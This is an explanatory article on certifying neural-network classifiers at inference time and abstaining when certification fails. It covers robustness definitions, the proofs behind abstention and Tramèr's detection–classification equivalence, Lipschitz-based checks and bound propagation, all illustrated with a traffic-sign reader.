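# Certifying each input at inference time and abstaining when certification fails

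## What does it mean to certify each input and abstain otherwise?

With inference-time certification, a machine-learning classifier returns an answer only with a proof that no small change to the input would change that answer. The system attempts a new proof for each input. If the proof fails, the system abstains, which means it withholds the answer and passes the case to a fallback. The method comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier err.

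A classifier maps each input to one label from a fixed list. In car software that reads traffic signs, for example, the input is a camera image, stored as a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and the labels include "stop" and "speed limit 50". A neural network computes a score, called a logit, for each label, and the answer is the label with the highest score. If the top two scores are 7.1 for "stop" and 6.8 for "speed limit 50", the answer is "stop", by a margin of 0.3.

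A small change to an image's pixels shifts the network's score for each class slightly, and a well-chosen change can alter which class scores highest. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reprints the classic example, in which faint noise changes a network's prediction from "panda" to "gibbon". It also lists patches that made driving systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

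Proving anything about "small" changes requires defining "small", usually with a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. The perturbation set contains every change of size at most some radius ε. With ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel may change at once, each by up to two brightness steps out of 255. A sticker on a sign falls outside that set because it changes a few pixels by much more than that. Mangal and colleagues accept this limitation, partly because they doubt that anyone can define "looks the same to a person" in a form that supports a proof.

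A classifier F is *locally robust* at an input x, for a radius ε, if it gives the same answer on every input within ε of x:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x′) = F(x), for every x′.

This is a condition on sameness and not on truth. A sign reader that calls everything "stop" is locally robust at every image.

### Why some inputs must go unanswered

Only a sign reader that gives every image the same label is locally robust everywhere. If a reader labels one image "stop" and another "speed limit 50", we can blend the first into the second in steps smaller than ε. The label must change at some step, and the images on either side of that step are within ε of each other but have different labels, so the reader is locally robust at neither. Better training cannot avoid this, because the argument requires only a connected input space, one in which small steps lead from any input to any other. *Globally-Robust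 Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) likewise notes that every non-degenerate model has inputs arbitrarily close to a decision boundary, the surface where the answer switches.

A one-dimensional example shows both the difficulty and the way out. Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, such as the redness of the sign, and the classifier answers "stop" when x is at least 0.5 and "other" when it is below. Let ε = 0.1. At x = 0.75, the reachable inputs run from 0.65 to 0.85, and all of them get "stop". At x = 0.52, they run from 0.42 to 0.62, so some get "stop" and others get "other". The classifier is locally robust when x is below 0.4 or at least 0.6, but not in between, and changing the threshold would move this gap without removing it.

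We add a third output, ⊥, which the classifier returns whenever x lies in the gap. Any input that gets "stop" is then more than 0.2 away from any input that gets "other". An attacker who can shift x by up to 0.1 can move an input from "stop" into the gap, but not across it to "other".

Leino and colleagues formalize this idea by calling a model *globally robust* if no two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, receive different answers, where ⊥ does not count as different from any answer. A band half as wide, from 0.45 to 0.55, would already satisfy this definition at ε = 0.1, which is why they match global robustness at ε with local checks at ε/2. A model that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so it is of little use without a count of how often the model answers. Models are therefore trained to place the band where natural inputs rarely fall.

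### The certifier and the system around it

The distance to the boundary is easy to see with one number and one threshold, but a program has to establish it when there are thousands of pixels and millions of weights. A *certifier* is a procedure that tries to prove local robustness at a given input. It returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

A certifier is *sound* if it passes only inputs at which the classifier is locally robust, and *complete* if it passes all such inputs. In the redness example, a certifier that passes only inputs below 0.3 or above 0.7 is sound but incomplete, because it rejects 0.65, where the classifier is locally robust. A certifier that passes 0.58 is unsound, because the classifier is not locally robust there.

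A failed check can therefore have two causes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes them by giving its verifier three possible outputs: a proof, a counterexample (a nearby input with a different label), or an inconclusive result. Given enough time, a complete certifier always returns a proof or a counterexample. However, complete certification of deep networks is NP-complete, and the known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. Incomplete certifiers avoid this by approximating, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that the lost precision makes deep networks hard for them to verify.

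The deployed system wraps the classifier in the certifier. Writing C(x) for the certifier's output at radius ε, Mangal and colleagues define it as

F⊥(x) = F(x) if C(x) = 1, and ⊥ otherwise.

An answer released this way is a certified answer. The *fallback* is whatever handles the input after an abstention, such as a person, a slower check, a simpler model or a safe stop. For the car, the fallback might be to slow down and wait for the next frame.

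The x in this formula is the image the system receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Establishing what a pass proves about the unaltered image requires a short theorem. A failure proves nothing, and an attacker may try to cause one.

### Three uses of certification

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification, notes that different communities use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently. "Certified defence" is also used inconsistently, and Mangal and colleagues distinguish its meanings by the stage at which the certifier runs.

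The developer builds the certifier, or an approximation of it, into the training loss, so that the network learns weights that are easy to certify as well as accurate. This requires a certifier that is differentiable and fast enough to run on thousands of batches.

After training and before release, the developer can run the certifier over a labelled test set. The usual summary is *verified robust accuracy* (VRA), the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the certifier certifies as robust. Speed matters less here, though an input on which the certifier runs out of time counts against the score. VRA estimates how well the model will do on similar data under attack, but it does not show whether the model is robust around a particular new input. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) stress that robustness around one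 set of inputs does not imply robustness around others, and that no finite set of neighbourhoods can practically cover a high-dimensional input space.

At inference time, the certifier runs on each live input. Live inputs have no labels, so the system can check robustness but not correctness. The result does, however, apply to the specific input the system has to act on. The certifier also has to finish in time. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2021 verification competition in which leading tools could need five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of cases on a small network not trained for certification. That is too slow for a car approaching a junction. They conclude that certification is mainly useful when the developer trains the network for it from the start.

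### Why not prove robustness for every input in advance?

One proof covering the whole input space would make the live check unnecessary. The plain version of that proof cannot exist, for the reason given in the blended signs example, so researchers prove something weaker. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top label. Its property requires that whenever confidence at an input exceeds a threshold τ, every input within ε gets the same label. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this further, so that the property is violated only when two inputs within ε of each other get confident, conflicting labels.

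If the relaxed property were proved, a system could abstain whenever confidence fell below τ, replacing the per-input test with a comparison that takes almost no computation. But the proof is hard to get because it requires a global check. A local check fixes one known input and varies a second in a small ball around it, while a global check varies both over the whole input space. The standard construction duplicates the network, feeds one input to each copy and searches for a close pair with conflicting outputs. Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Within a small ball, many neurons stay on one side of zero, so the verifier can treat them exactly. Over the whole input space far fewer do, and exact search can grow exponentially with the number that don't.

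Early results covered only small networks. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) found that two exact methods could not finish within 24 hours on a network with 64 hidden neurons. Their approximate method handled 5,824 neurons in three and a half hours, but it bounds how much the scores can change and does not determine whether the label changes.

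The 2024 confidence-based method could prove properties about labels for networks of about 15 ReLU neurons, while the 2026 tool can do so for networks of 500. The tool's largest test network takes 561 sensor values from a wearable device and classifies the wearer's activity. With inputs scaled from −1 to 1, the tool proved the stricter property over the entire input space in 1.4 seconds at ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.6. At ε = 0.01, it ran out of time or memory at every threshold tested except 0.99, although it also proved the relaxed property at 0.9. The proof for a deeper network of 300 neurons, built for aircraft collision avoidance, took 6,742 seconds at τ = 0.7 and covers only part of the input space.

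Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a traffic-sign recognition network of 6,287 neurons in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. They also bounded changes in score, and they verified pairs of images only within small boxes around individual seed images, far short of all possible images. With time limits of half an hour to two hours, their method and the faster one it builds on together settled 42 of 117 problems.

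Another obstacle, besides size, is that a proof over the whole space of images has to cover meaningless noise, which makes up nearly all of it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that there is generally no formal description of the meaningful images. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning a program that generates realistic inputs, then estimating from samples how often the classifier fails to be robust on them.

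Sampling works for much larger networks but supports a weaker conclusion. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw a large random sample and measure the distance from each input to the nearest change of label. For each confidence level, they report the smallest distance among the sampled inputs that the network classifies with at least that confidence. Their main setting uses 989,534 images, regardless of network size. The theory gives a 99% probability that, among future inputs at or above a given confidence level, fewer than 1% have a label change closer than the distance reported for that level. This holds if future inputs come from the same distribution and at least 1% of them reach that level. The largest network they applied this method to has about 9.5 million parameters.

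They measured the distances for that network with an attack, which searches for a nearby misclassified image and can miss one that exists. The 1% figure therefore reflects only what the attack can find. When they used a sound certifier instead, they cut the sample to 31,635 images, used networks of at most 1.7 million parameters and accepted a bound of 5%. Even a flawless run would not show whether the sign now in front of the car belongs to the fragile 1%, because it describes a population. A per-input check addresses that question.

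A proof made in advance can cover inputs that do not exist yet, which no per-input check can do. Wang and colleagues applied their method to a simulated cruise-control system that judges the distance to the car ahead from camera images. They bounded the effect of small image changes on the distance estimate and added the worst ordinary error in their data. The total was 0.1298, within the 0.14 that the controller can tolerate, which supports a safety argument for the next three seconds of driving. Wang and colleagues also judged local certification too slow to run live in most practical systems. That was fair for the general-purpose certifiers of the time, but a year earlier Leino and colleagues had trained networks whose live checks added almost no computation.

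## What does a passed check prove?

Mangal and colleagues prove that if an attacker can change an image by at most ε, an answer that passes the check is the one the model would have given to the original image. This holds even though the system never sees the original and cannot compare its answers to the two images.

The proof is short. Call the original image x₀ and the received image x.

1. The attacker changed x₀ by at most ε, so x₀ and x are at most ε apart.
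2. Distance is the same in both directions, so x₀ is one of the inputs within ε of x.
3. The certifier passed x, and it is sound, so the model gives every input within ε of x the answer it gives x.
4. Therefore F(x₀) = F(x).

The argument does not depend on how the attacker chose the change, what they knew about the model or how much computing power they had. It also covers camera noise of size up to ε.

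Suppose the sign reader from the redness example, with its threshold at 0.5 and ε = 0.1, receives 0.65. Every value from 0.55 to 0.75 gets "stop", so the check passes. The original value lay somewhere in that range, so the model would have answered "stop" for it too.

Step 2 matters when the perturbation set is not a norm ball, because the check has to cover the changes that lead back from the received image to the original. Norms are symmetric, so the same ball covers changes in both directions. But if an attacker could only darken pixels, the check would have to cover brightening them.

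### The same answer, right or wrong

Mangal and colleagues word their conclusion as "x is not an adversarial example", which here means only that the alteration did not change the model's answer to the original. That answer may be wrong, so the system can certify a wrong answer without any attack. For example, the model labels a faded stop sign with redness 0.35 "other", and the check passes because the model gives everything from 0.25 to 0.45 the same label.

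Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, gave an earlier version of this guarantee that refers to the true class. If x passes, it cannot be a misclassified image made by changing a correctly classified original by at most ε. They add that the network "could still be predicting the wrong class", since it may have misclassified the original too. The check doesn't establish how often certified answers are correct, which has to be measured on labelled data.

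Wong and Kolter also describe the check as a detector with no false negatives, meaning that the system abstains on every attack within ε that changes the model's answer. It also abstains on many harmless inputs, so an abstention does not prove that an input was attacked.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the way researchers present such results. They point out that adversarial examples can themselves be certified and warn that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". The cases they have in mind do not contradict the theorem. An attacker who can change redness by 0.4 can move a sign from 0.75 to 0.35, where the system certifies "other", but the theorem does not apply because the change is larger than ε. Or suppose a real stop sign has redness 0.45, which the model already gets wrong, and an attacker moves it to 0.38. The altered image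 is misclassified and certified, but the alteration did not change the answer.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker keeps within the certified radius, but they rightly warn that a pass doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the image. Wong and Kolter observed that the inputs their networks misclassified tended to lie closer to the decision boundary, which suggests treating a large certified radius as reassuring. Cullen and colleagues regard this as a heuristic with no theory behind it.

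The theorem compares the certified answer with the bare model F's answer for the original input, but the full system F⊥ might have abstained on that input. For example, if the original has redness 0.55, the system abstains because values down to 0.45 are within reach. An attacker who moves it to 0.65 gets the answer "stop". Attackers can therefore turn an abstention into an answer, but only the answer the bare model would have given for the original.

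### Comparing any two inputs

The theorem concerns one received image and its unknown original. Global robustness covers the system as a whole, by comparing all pairs of inputs. To state it formally, Leino and colleagues define a relation between outputs, written here as ≈. Two outputs c₁ and c₂ satisfy c₁ ≈ c₂ if they are equal or if at least one of them is ⊥. A system G is globally robust at ε if

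‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε ⟹ G(x₁) ≈ G(x₂), for all x₁ and x₂.

With ordinary equality in place of ≈, only a constant classifier could satisfy the rule on the blended signs, because equality is transitive. The relation ≈ is not transitive, because "stop" ≈ ⊥ and ⊥ ≈ "speed limit 50" both hold, while "stop" ≈ "speed limit 50" does not. The classifier's output can therefore change from "stop" to ⊥ to "speed limit 50" along a blend of the two signs without breaking the rule.

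Athavale and colleagues describe another way to make the definition satisfiable, used by earlier methods for verifying fairness. These methods split the input space by categorical features and compare only inputs in the same part, so the label may change only where a categorical value changes. This can work for a form with yes-or-no fields, but not for images, where every feature is a continuous brightness value.

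Global robustness is also a different kind of property from local robustness. Local robustness at a known image x is a safety property, which means that it rules out some bad event and that a single run of the program is enough to show a violation. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) explains that because the answer at x is already known, running the network once on a nearby x′ settles whether x′ is a counterexample. Showing that a system lacks global robustness takes at least two runs, such as one that returns "stop" on an image and another that returns "speed limit 50" on a neighbouring image.

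A *2-safety property* is one whose violations take two runs of a program to show. Athavale and colleagues classify global robustness as a 2-safety property, along with certain rules about information flow in secure software, which also compare two runs of one program on different inputs.

A deployed system cannot test pairs of inputs as they arrive, because it handles one input at a time and an attacker shows it only one member of the pair. Local certification instead requires each answered input to pass a test that covers all its neighbours, including any the system never receives. If every answered input passes its test, all pairs of answers meet the two-run condition.

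### The midpoint proof

If the system checks each input at radius ε, it gives the same answer to any two inputs that pass and are within 2ε of each other.

Suppose the system answers both x₁ and x₂, and they are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint, m = (x₁ + x₂)/2, is then at most ε from each. The check at x₁ passed, so F(m) = F(x₁), and the check at x₂ passed, so F(m) = F(x₂). Therefore F(x₁) = F(x₂).

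With both radii halved, this is the match that Leino and colleagues draw between local checks at ε/2 and global robustness at ε.

This is why conflicting answers in the redness example are always more than 0.2 apart. Suppose the system answered "other" at 0.42 and "stop" at 0.60, which are 0.18 apart. For the check at 0.42 to pass, the model would have to answer "other" at the midpoint, 0.51. For the check at 0.60 to pass, it would have to answer "stop" there. The model answers "stop" at 0.51, so the check at 0.42 fails.

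The proof works only if the midpoint is a possible input, as it always is for images with real-valued pixels. Suppose instead that the input is a switch with two settings, 0 and 1. A check at radius 0.5 passes both settings, because no other possible input is that close to either. The system may then give them different answers, although they are only 1 apart.

### Which radius to check

A developer who expects changes of size up to ε can therefore run the check at ε or at ε/2, which give different protection. In the redness example, suppose the attacker can shift the input by up to 0.1. A check at 0.05 abstains only on inputs from 0.45 to 0.55, a range half as wide as with a check at 0.1, so it answers more often.

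With the narrower band, an attacker can make the system give a different answer from the one the bare model gives to the original input. Suppose the original is 0.52, to which the bare model answers "stop", and the attacker moves it to 0.42. Every value from 0.37 to 0.47 gets "other", so the check at 0.05 passes and the system answers "other". Global robustness at 0.1 still holds, because the system would have abstained on 0.52, and an abstention doesn't count as a conflicting answer.

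A check at ε/2 protects the originals that the system would have answered. A check at ε ensures that every certified answer matches the bare model's answer on the original, even if the system would have abstained on that original. If the original also passes the check at ε, an attacker must change it by more than 2ε to get a conflicting answer.

### What the proofs assume about data

Neither proof assumes anything about the data, so both hold for photographs, altered photographs, random noise and inputs unlike anything in the training set. A system that always abstains also satisfies both results, though its verified robust accuracy (VRA) is zero.

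A guarantee about accuracy needs assumptions. Mangal and colleagues prove that VRA over the whole population of natural inputs is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size at most ε. They assume that natural inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that the true label stays the same everywhere within ε of a natural input. Without the second assumption, altering a sign could change what it really shows, and the model would then be wrong to repeat its original answer. The bound also depends on the population VRA, which a test set can only estimate.

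### How much does the option to abstain buy?

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if we ignore computing time, allowing a system to abstain at most doubles the attack radius it can withstand, compared with a system that must always answer. We might expect a much larger gain, because flagging a suspicious image seems easier than labeling it correctly.

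Tramèr shows how to build either of two kinds of robust model from the other. The first is a classifier that cannot abstain. It is robust on an image at ε/2 if it gives the true label to every image within ε/2 of it, including the image itself. The second is a detector, a classifier that can abstain by outputting ⊥. To be robust at ε, it must give the true label to the unaltered image, but it may give either the true label or ⊥ to any other image within ε.

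A detector can be turned into a classifier that runs the detector on the received image and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the received image for any input that the detector does label, and uses that label. If there is no such input, the classifier guesses. Suppose the detector is robust on the original image at ε, and the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2. The search always finds an input, because the original is within ε/2 of the received image and the detector labels it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, where the detector gives only the true label or ⊥, so the label must be the true one.

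For example, the redness system with its check at 0.1 is robust as a detector at 0.2 for a real stop sign at 0.65, because any shift of up to 0.2 yields either "stop" or ⊥. If an attacker shifts the sign by 0.1, to 0.55, the system abstains. The search covers 0.45 to 0.65 and finds answered inputs only from 0.6 upwards, all labelled "stop". Inputs labelled "other" are below 0.4, outside the search range.

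A classifier can be turned into a detector that runs the classifier on the received image, then searches within ε/2 of that image for an input the classifier labels differently. The detector abstains if such an input exists and otherwise releases the label. This is inference-time certification at radius ε/2 with a complete certifier, and the proof uses the midpoint argument again. Suppose the classifier is robust on the original image at ε/2, and the detector answers on an altered image within ε of it. The midpoint between the two images is within ε/2 of each, so the classifier must give it the same label as both. The detector's answer is therefore the true label. Tramèr notes that a certified classifier can do this efficiently, but will abstain more often than the ideal version if its certifier is incomplete.

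The theorem's guarantee requires either an exhaustive search for a disagreeing neighbour or a proof that none exists. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that applies the same rule but searches with an attack algorithm. The detector performed well against strong attacks in the paper's tests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its answers because the search can miss a disagreeing neighbour.

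Tramèr compares his result to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to messages so that a receiver can detect or repair damage. A code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid message, so 001 becomes 000. Two flips can turn 000 into 011, which the receiver can recognize as damaged but would wrongly correct to 111. In this comparison, unaltered images correspond to valid messages, abstaining to detecting an error, and classifying to correcting it.

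The classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on unaltered images as the detector. Building a detector from a classifier can lose accuracy on these images, because the detector abstains on any that lie too near a boundary. Its accuracy on them is guaranteed only to be at least the classifier's accuracy under attack.

### The role of computing power

The first construction is impractical for neural networks because finding an answered input near the received one can be intractable. Tramèr argues that the equivalence is still informative because it requires no additional training data, and the evidence he cites suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, training against attacks already achieves 100% robust accuracy on the training images but falls short on new ones.

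The restriction matters in theory. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) limit the computing power of both attacker and defender and let the attacker submit any input, however far from a natural one. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task on which a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attackers, while every fixed model of limited size trained on the same budget fails. The task is generative, meaning that an input can have many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues point out that Tramèr's equivalence does not cover that setting, so the two results are compatible. Their result leaves open whether computation at inference time could also gain more than a factor of two in some classification problem with bounded changes to the input.

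### Testing published claims against the equivalence

Tramèr used the equivalence to judge 14 published detection defences, most of which relied on statistical tests or other heuristics rather than proofs. Their developers had tested them on CIFAR-10, MNIST's handwritten digits or ImageNet's larger photographs. For each defence, he estimated the robust accuracy implied by its reported figures at radius ε. Where the developers gave only error rates, he added up the false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary mistakes. This can count one image more than once, so it tends to understate the robust accuracy they claimed. He then looked up how well strong robust classifiers of the time did at ε/2.

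For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any then known. One detector for CIFAR-10 reportedly had a robust accuracy of at least 75% against ℓ2 changes of size 2.9. By the equivalence, that implies an inefficient classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy against changes of size 1.45, a size at which the best actual classifier reached 30%. Another detector supposedly withstood changes of size 8.9 to MNIST digits, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can replace one digit with another.

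None of the detectors' developers had announced a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that nobody had adapted to the detector. Stronger attacks later broke some of these detectors.

Certified defences avoid this problem because their figures rest on proofs, and their results closely fit the predicted pattern. The certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Each detector figure is within two points of the classifier's at half the radius. Tramèr cautions that this match is weaker evidence, because unlimited computing power would plainly help with certification.

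These figures also show the practical benefit of the factor of two. At 8/255, the option to abstain raised certified accuracy from 33% to 37%, and the ideal construction would have given 39%. Abstention can make a moderately robust network more useful, but it cannot make up for having little robustness at half the radius.

### When abstaining has a cost

The full factor of two depends on a lenient scoring rule that never counts abstaining on an altered image as an error, even if the alteration is minute. Chen and colleagues instead choose a fraction α between 0 and 1 and count an abstention as an error whenever the change is no larger than αε. Abstaining on larger changes, up to ε, still doesn't count as an error.

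They analyse a system for two classes that abstains on everything within δε of the boundary, where the developer chooses δ. To withstand attacks of size ε under the new scoring, the underlying classifier must be robust at a radius of

max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

The first term ensures that the system still answers after a small change, and the second ensures that a large change does not move the input all the way across the band. The required radius is smallest when the two terms are equal, at δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives a radius of (1 + α)ε/2. At α = 0 this is ε/2, as in Tramèr's result. At α = 1/2 it is 3ε/4, and at α = 1 it is ε, so the option to abstain has no benefit. Chen and colleagues prove that for some simple data no system can do better than their bound.

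In the redness example, if the attack size is 0.2 and α is 1/2, the system must still answer correctly after a shift of up to 0.1. The best band extends 0.05 on each side of the threshold. A stop sign at 0.65 is just far enough from the threshold. A shift of 0.1 takes it to 0.55, where the system still answers "stop", and a shift of 0.2 takes it to 0.45, where the system abstains. With the wider band from 0.4 to 0.6, the system would already abstain after the smaller shift.

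## How is an input certified fast enough to answer in time?

The fastest certifiers do nearly all their work before the system goes live. The developer computes an upper limit on how quickly the network's scores can change as the input changes. When an input arrives, the system compares that limit with the gaps between the scores for that input. More precise certifiers analyse the network again around each input, which can take seconds or minutes.

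### The Lipschitz check

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Certification needs a constant of this kind for the gap between two labels' scores. Writing fᵢ(x) for the score of label i, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, define a margin bound Lᵢⱼ as a number that satisfies

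|(fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x)) − (fⱼ(x′) − fᵢ(x′))| ≤ Lᵢⱼ ‖x − x′‖, for all x and x′.

Suppose label j has the highest score at x. Within ε of x, its lead over label i can shrink by at most εLᵢⱼ. The check therefore passes x if

fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) > εLᵢⱼ, for every other label i,

because then no label can overtake j.

Suppose a sign reader scores an image 4.0 for "stop", 2.5 for "speed limit 50" and 1.0 for "yield", with a margin bound of 5 for every pair of classes. "Stop" leads by 1.5, so the certified radius is 1.5/5 = 0.3. The image passes at ε = 0.25, where the lead can shrink by at most 1.25, but fails at ε = 0.35, where it might shrink by 1.75.

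The program has to test every rival label, because the runner-up does not always give the smallest radius. If the margin bound between "stop" and "yield" were 12, for example, the lead of 3.0 over "yield" would give a radius of only 0.25.

The check is sound but incomplete, because the bound describes the fastest change anywhere in the input space, and the scores near this image may change much more slowly.

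The certified radius also depends on how the developer bounds the gap. Leino and colleagues describe a simple version that bounds each score separately and adds the two constants, which allows for one score falling at its maximum rate while the other rises at its own. If the whole list of scores moves by at most L times the ℓ2 size of the input change, both cannot happen at once, and the gap changes by at most √2·L times that size rather than 2L times. With L = 3 and a lead of 1.5, the certified radius is 0.35 instead of 0.25.

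### Bounding a network layer by layer

A network applies its layers in turn, so the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the ℓ2 constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its constant is 1. For the last layer, Tobler and colleagues use the length of the difference between the two labels' rows of weights, which gives a separate bound for each pair of labels.

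The product of the layer norms can be far too high. Suppose the redness classifier is a small network with two hidden neurons, which compute 2x and x. Its output is 2x − x − 0.5 = x − 0.5, and a positive output means "stop". The output changes at rate 1, but the first layer has norm √5 and the second has norm √2, so the product is about 3.16. At x = 0.7, the boundary at x = 0.5 is 0.2 away, yet the check certifies a radius of only 0.2/3.16 ≈ 0.06.

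Slack of this kind builds up over many layers. For a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues computed a bound on the order of ten million, which would turn a lead of 10 into a certified radius of about one millionth. Better estimation alone would not fix this, because the outputs of conventional networks really can change very quickly. *Lipschitz Thinking* plots the top label's lead around one CIFAR-10 image. In a standard 56-layer network, the lead falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network built for certification has a certified radius of about 0.24.

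A local Lipschitz constant covers only the ball around the current input and is often much smaller than a global one, but the system has to compute it again for every input, which takes more time and memory. Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of inputs that one classifier certifies with local constants, another classifier gives the same answers and certifies them all with a global constant. In their construction, the score rises at a steady rate with distance from the boundary, as x − 0.5 does. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier, or that the product of layer norms will be close to its true Lipschitz constant.

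### Training with ⊥ as an extra class

Leino and colleagues call their networks GloRo Nets, for "globally robust". They add a score for ⊥ to the network's ordinary scores:

f⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of (fᵢ(x) + εLᵢⱼ),

where j is again the top label. This is the score that the strongest rival could reach if the whole possible change in the gap went its way. In the sign example, f⊥ is 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 at ε = 0.25, so "stop" wins with 4.0. At ε = 0.35, f⊥ is 4.25 and ⊥ wins. Choosing the highest score therefore gives the same result as running the check.

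Training needs few other changes. Every training image keeps its true label, ⊥ is never the correct answer, and the developer uses an ordinary classification loss. That loss now also penalizes a correct label when ⊥ scores too high. Widening the lead or shrinking the layer norms reduces the penalty, so training pushes down the same product that the live check uses. Leino and colleagues got better results from a two-part loss, in which one part rewards correct labels and the other penalizes the difference between the network's output probabilities with and without ⊥. A weight on the second part sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for robustness.

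On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the bound to 15.8. A search for the fastest actual change in the scores found a rate of 11.0, so the bound was at most about 44% too high. Using 11.0 in the check would have raised VRA from 58% to about 64%, but a rate found by search is not a valid upper bound. The network classified 77.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85.7% for standard training.

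The developer computes the final bound once, after training. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier and proved its code correct with a program verifier, partly because they had found faults in the original GloRo code. Their slower, safer calculation of the bounds took 20 minutes on a laptop for a network with 1,664 hidden neurons that classifies small pictures of clothing, and hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, checking one set of scores took about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. This includes the time to read and print text, but not the time the network takes to produce the scores.

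### Larger networks with a constant of 1

A developer can also build each layer so that its norm is at most 1, which keeps the product at 1 however many layers there are. Orthogonal matrices are the usual choice because they preserve the length of every vector. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes three ways to obtain them:

- A penalty in the training loss pulls each matrix towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it.
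- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into a suitable matrix. For most such formulas the developer can store the resulting matrix after training, so the live network runs as fast as an ordinary one.
- The optimizer moves the weights only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

Until recently these methods worked only for small networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, note that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from being made larger. They take the third route. An exact step along the set of orthogonal matrices requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. They approximate it with the first few terms of a series, which is accurate enough because large networks train with small steps. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated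 error. They also replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with an operation that shifts some of the features by one position and so preserves length exactly.

Networks of one to two billion parameters trained on ImageNet with these changes improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. The check at inference time still only compares scores, so nearly all the waiting time at this size comes from running the network.

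### Bound propagation

The product of layer norms works best for ℓ2 changes, and Leino and colleagues found that its ℓ∞ counterpart gives loose bounds. *Bound propagation* is slower but usually more precise for ℓ∞ changes, because it computes which values each neuron can take when the input is within ε of the given image.

The simplest form computes a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, layer by layer. In the small redness network, at x = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the input runs from 0.6 to 0.8, so the first neuron lies between 1.2 and 1.6 and the second between 0.6 and 0.8. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the output of 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the check fails. No input in this range produces that output, because the first neuron equals 1.2 only at x = 0.6 and the second equals 0.8 only at x = 0.8.

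Linear relaxation avoids this error by writing each neuron as a formula in terms of the input. The output becomes 2x − x − 0.5 = x − 0.5, which is at least 0.1 over the whole range, so the check passes.

These formulas are exact as long as no ReLU's input can cross zero. Where one can, the certifier encloses that ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z ranges from −1 to 3, the ReLU's output is at most 0.75z + 0.75, the line joining the two ends of its graph, and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. α-CROWN searches for the values of α that give the best final bound. The certifier works backwards from the network's output, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines, until it has a linear function of the network's input. A simple formula gives that function's minimum over the perturbation set. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang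 and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods scale to networks with millions of neurons.

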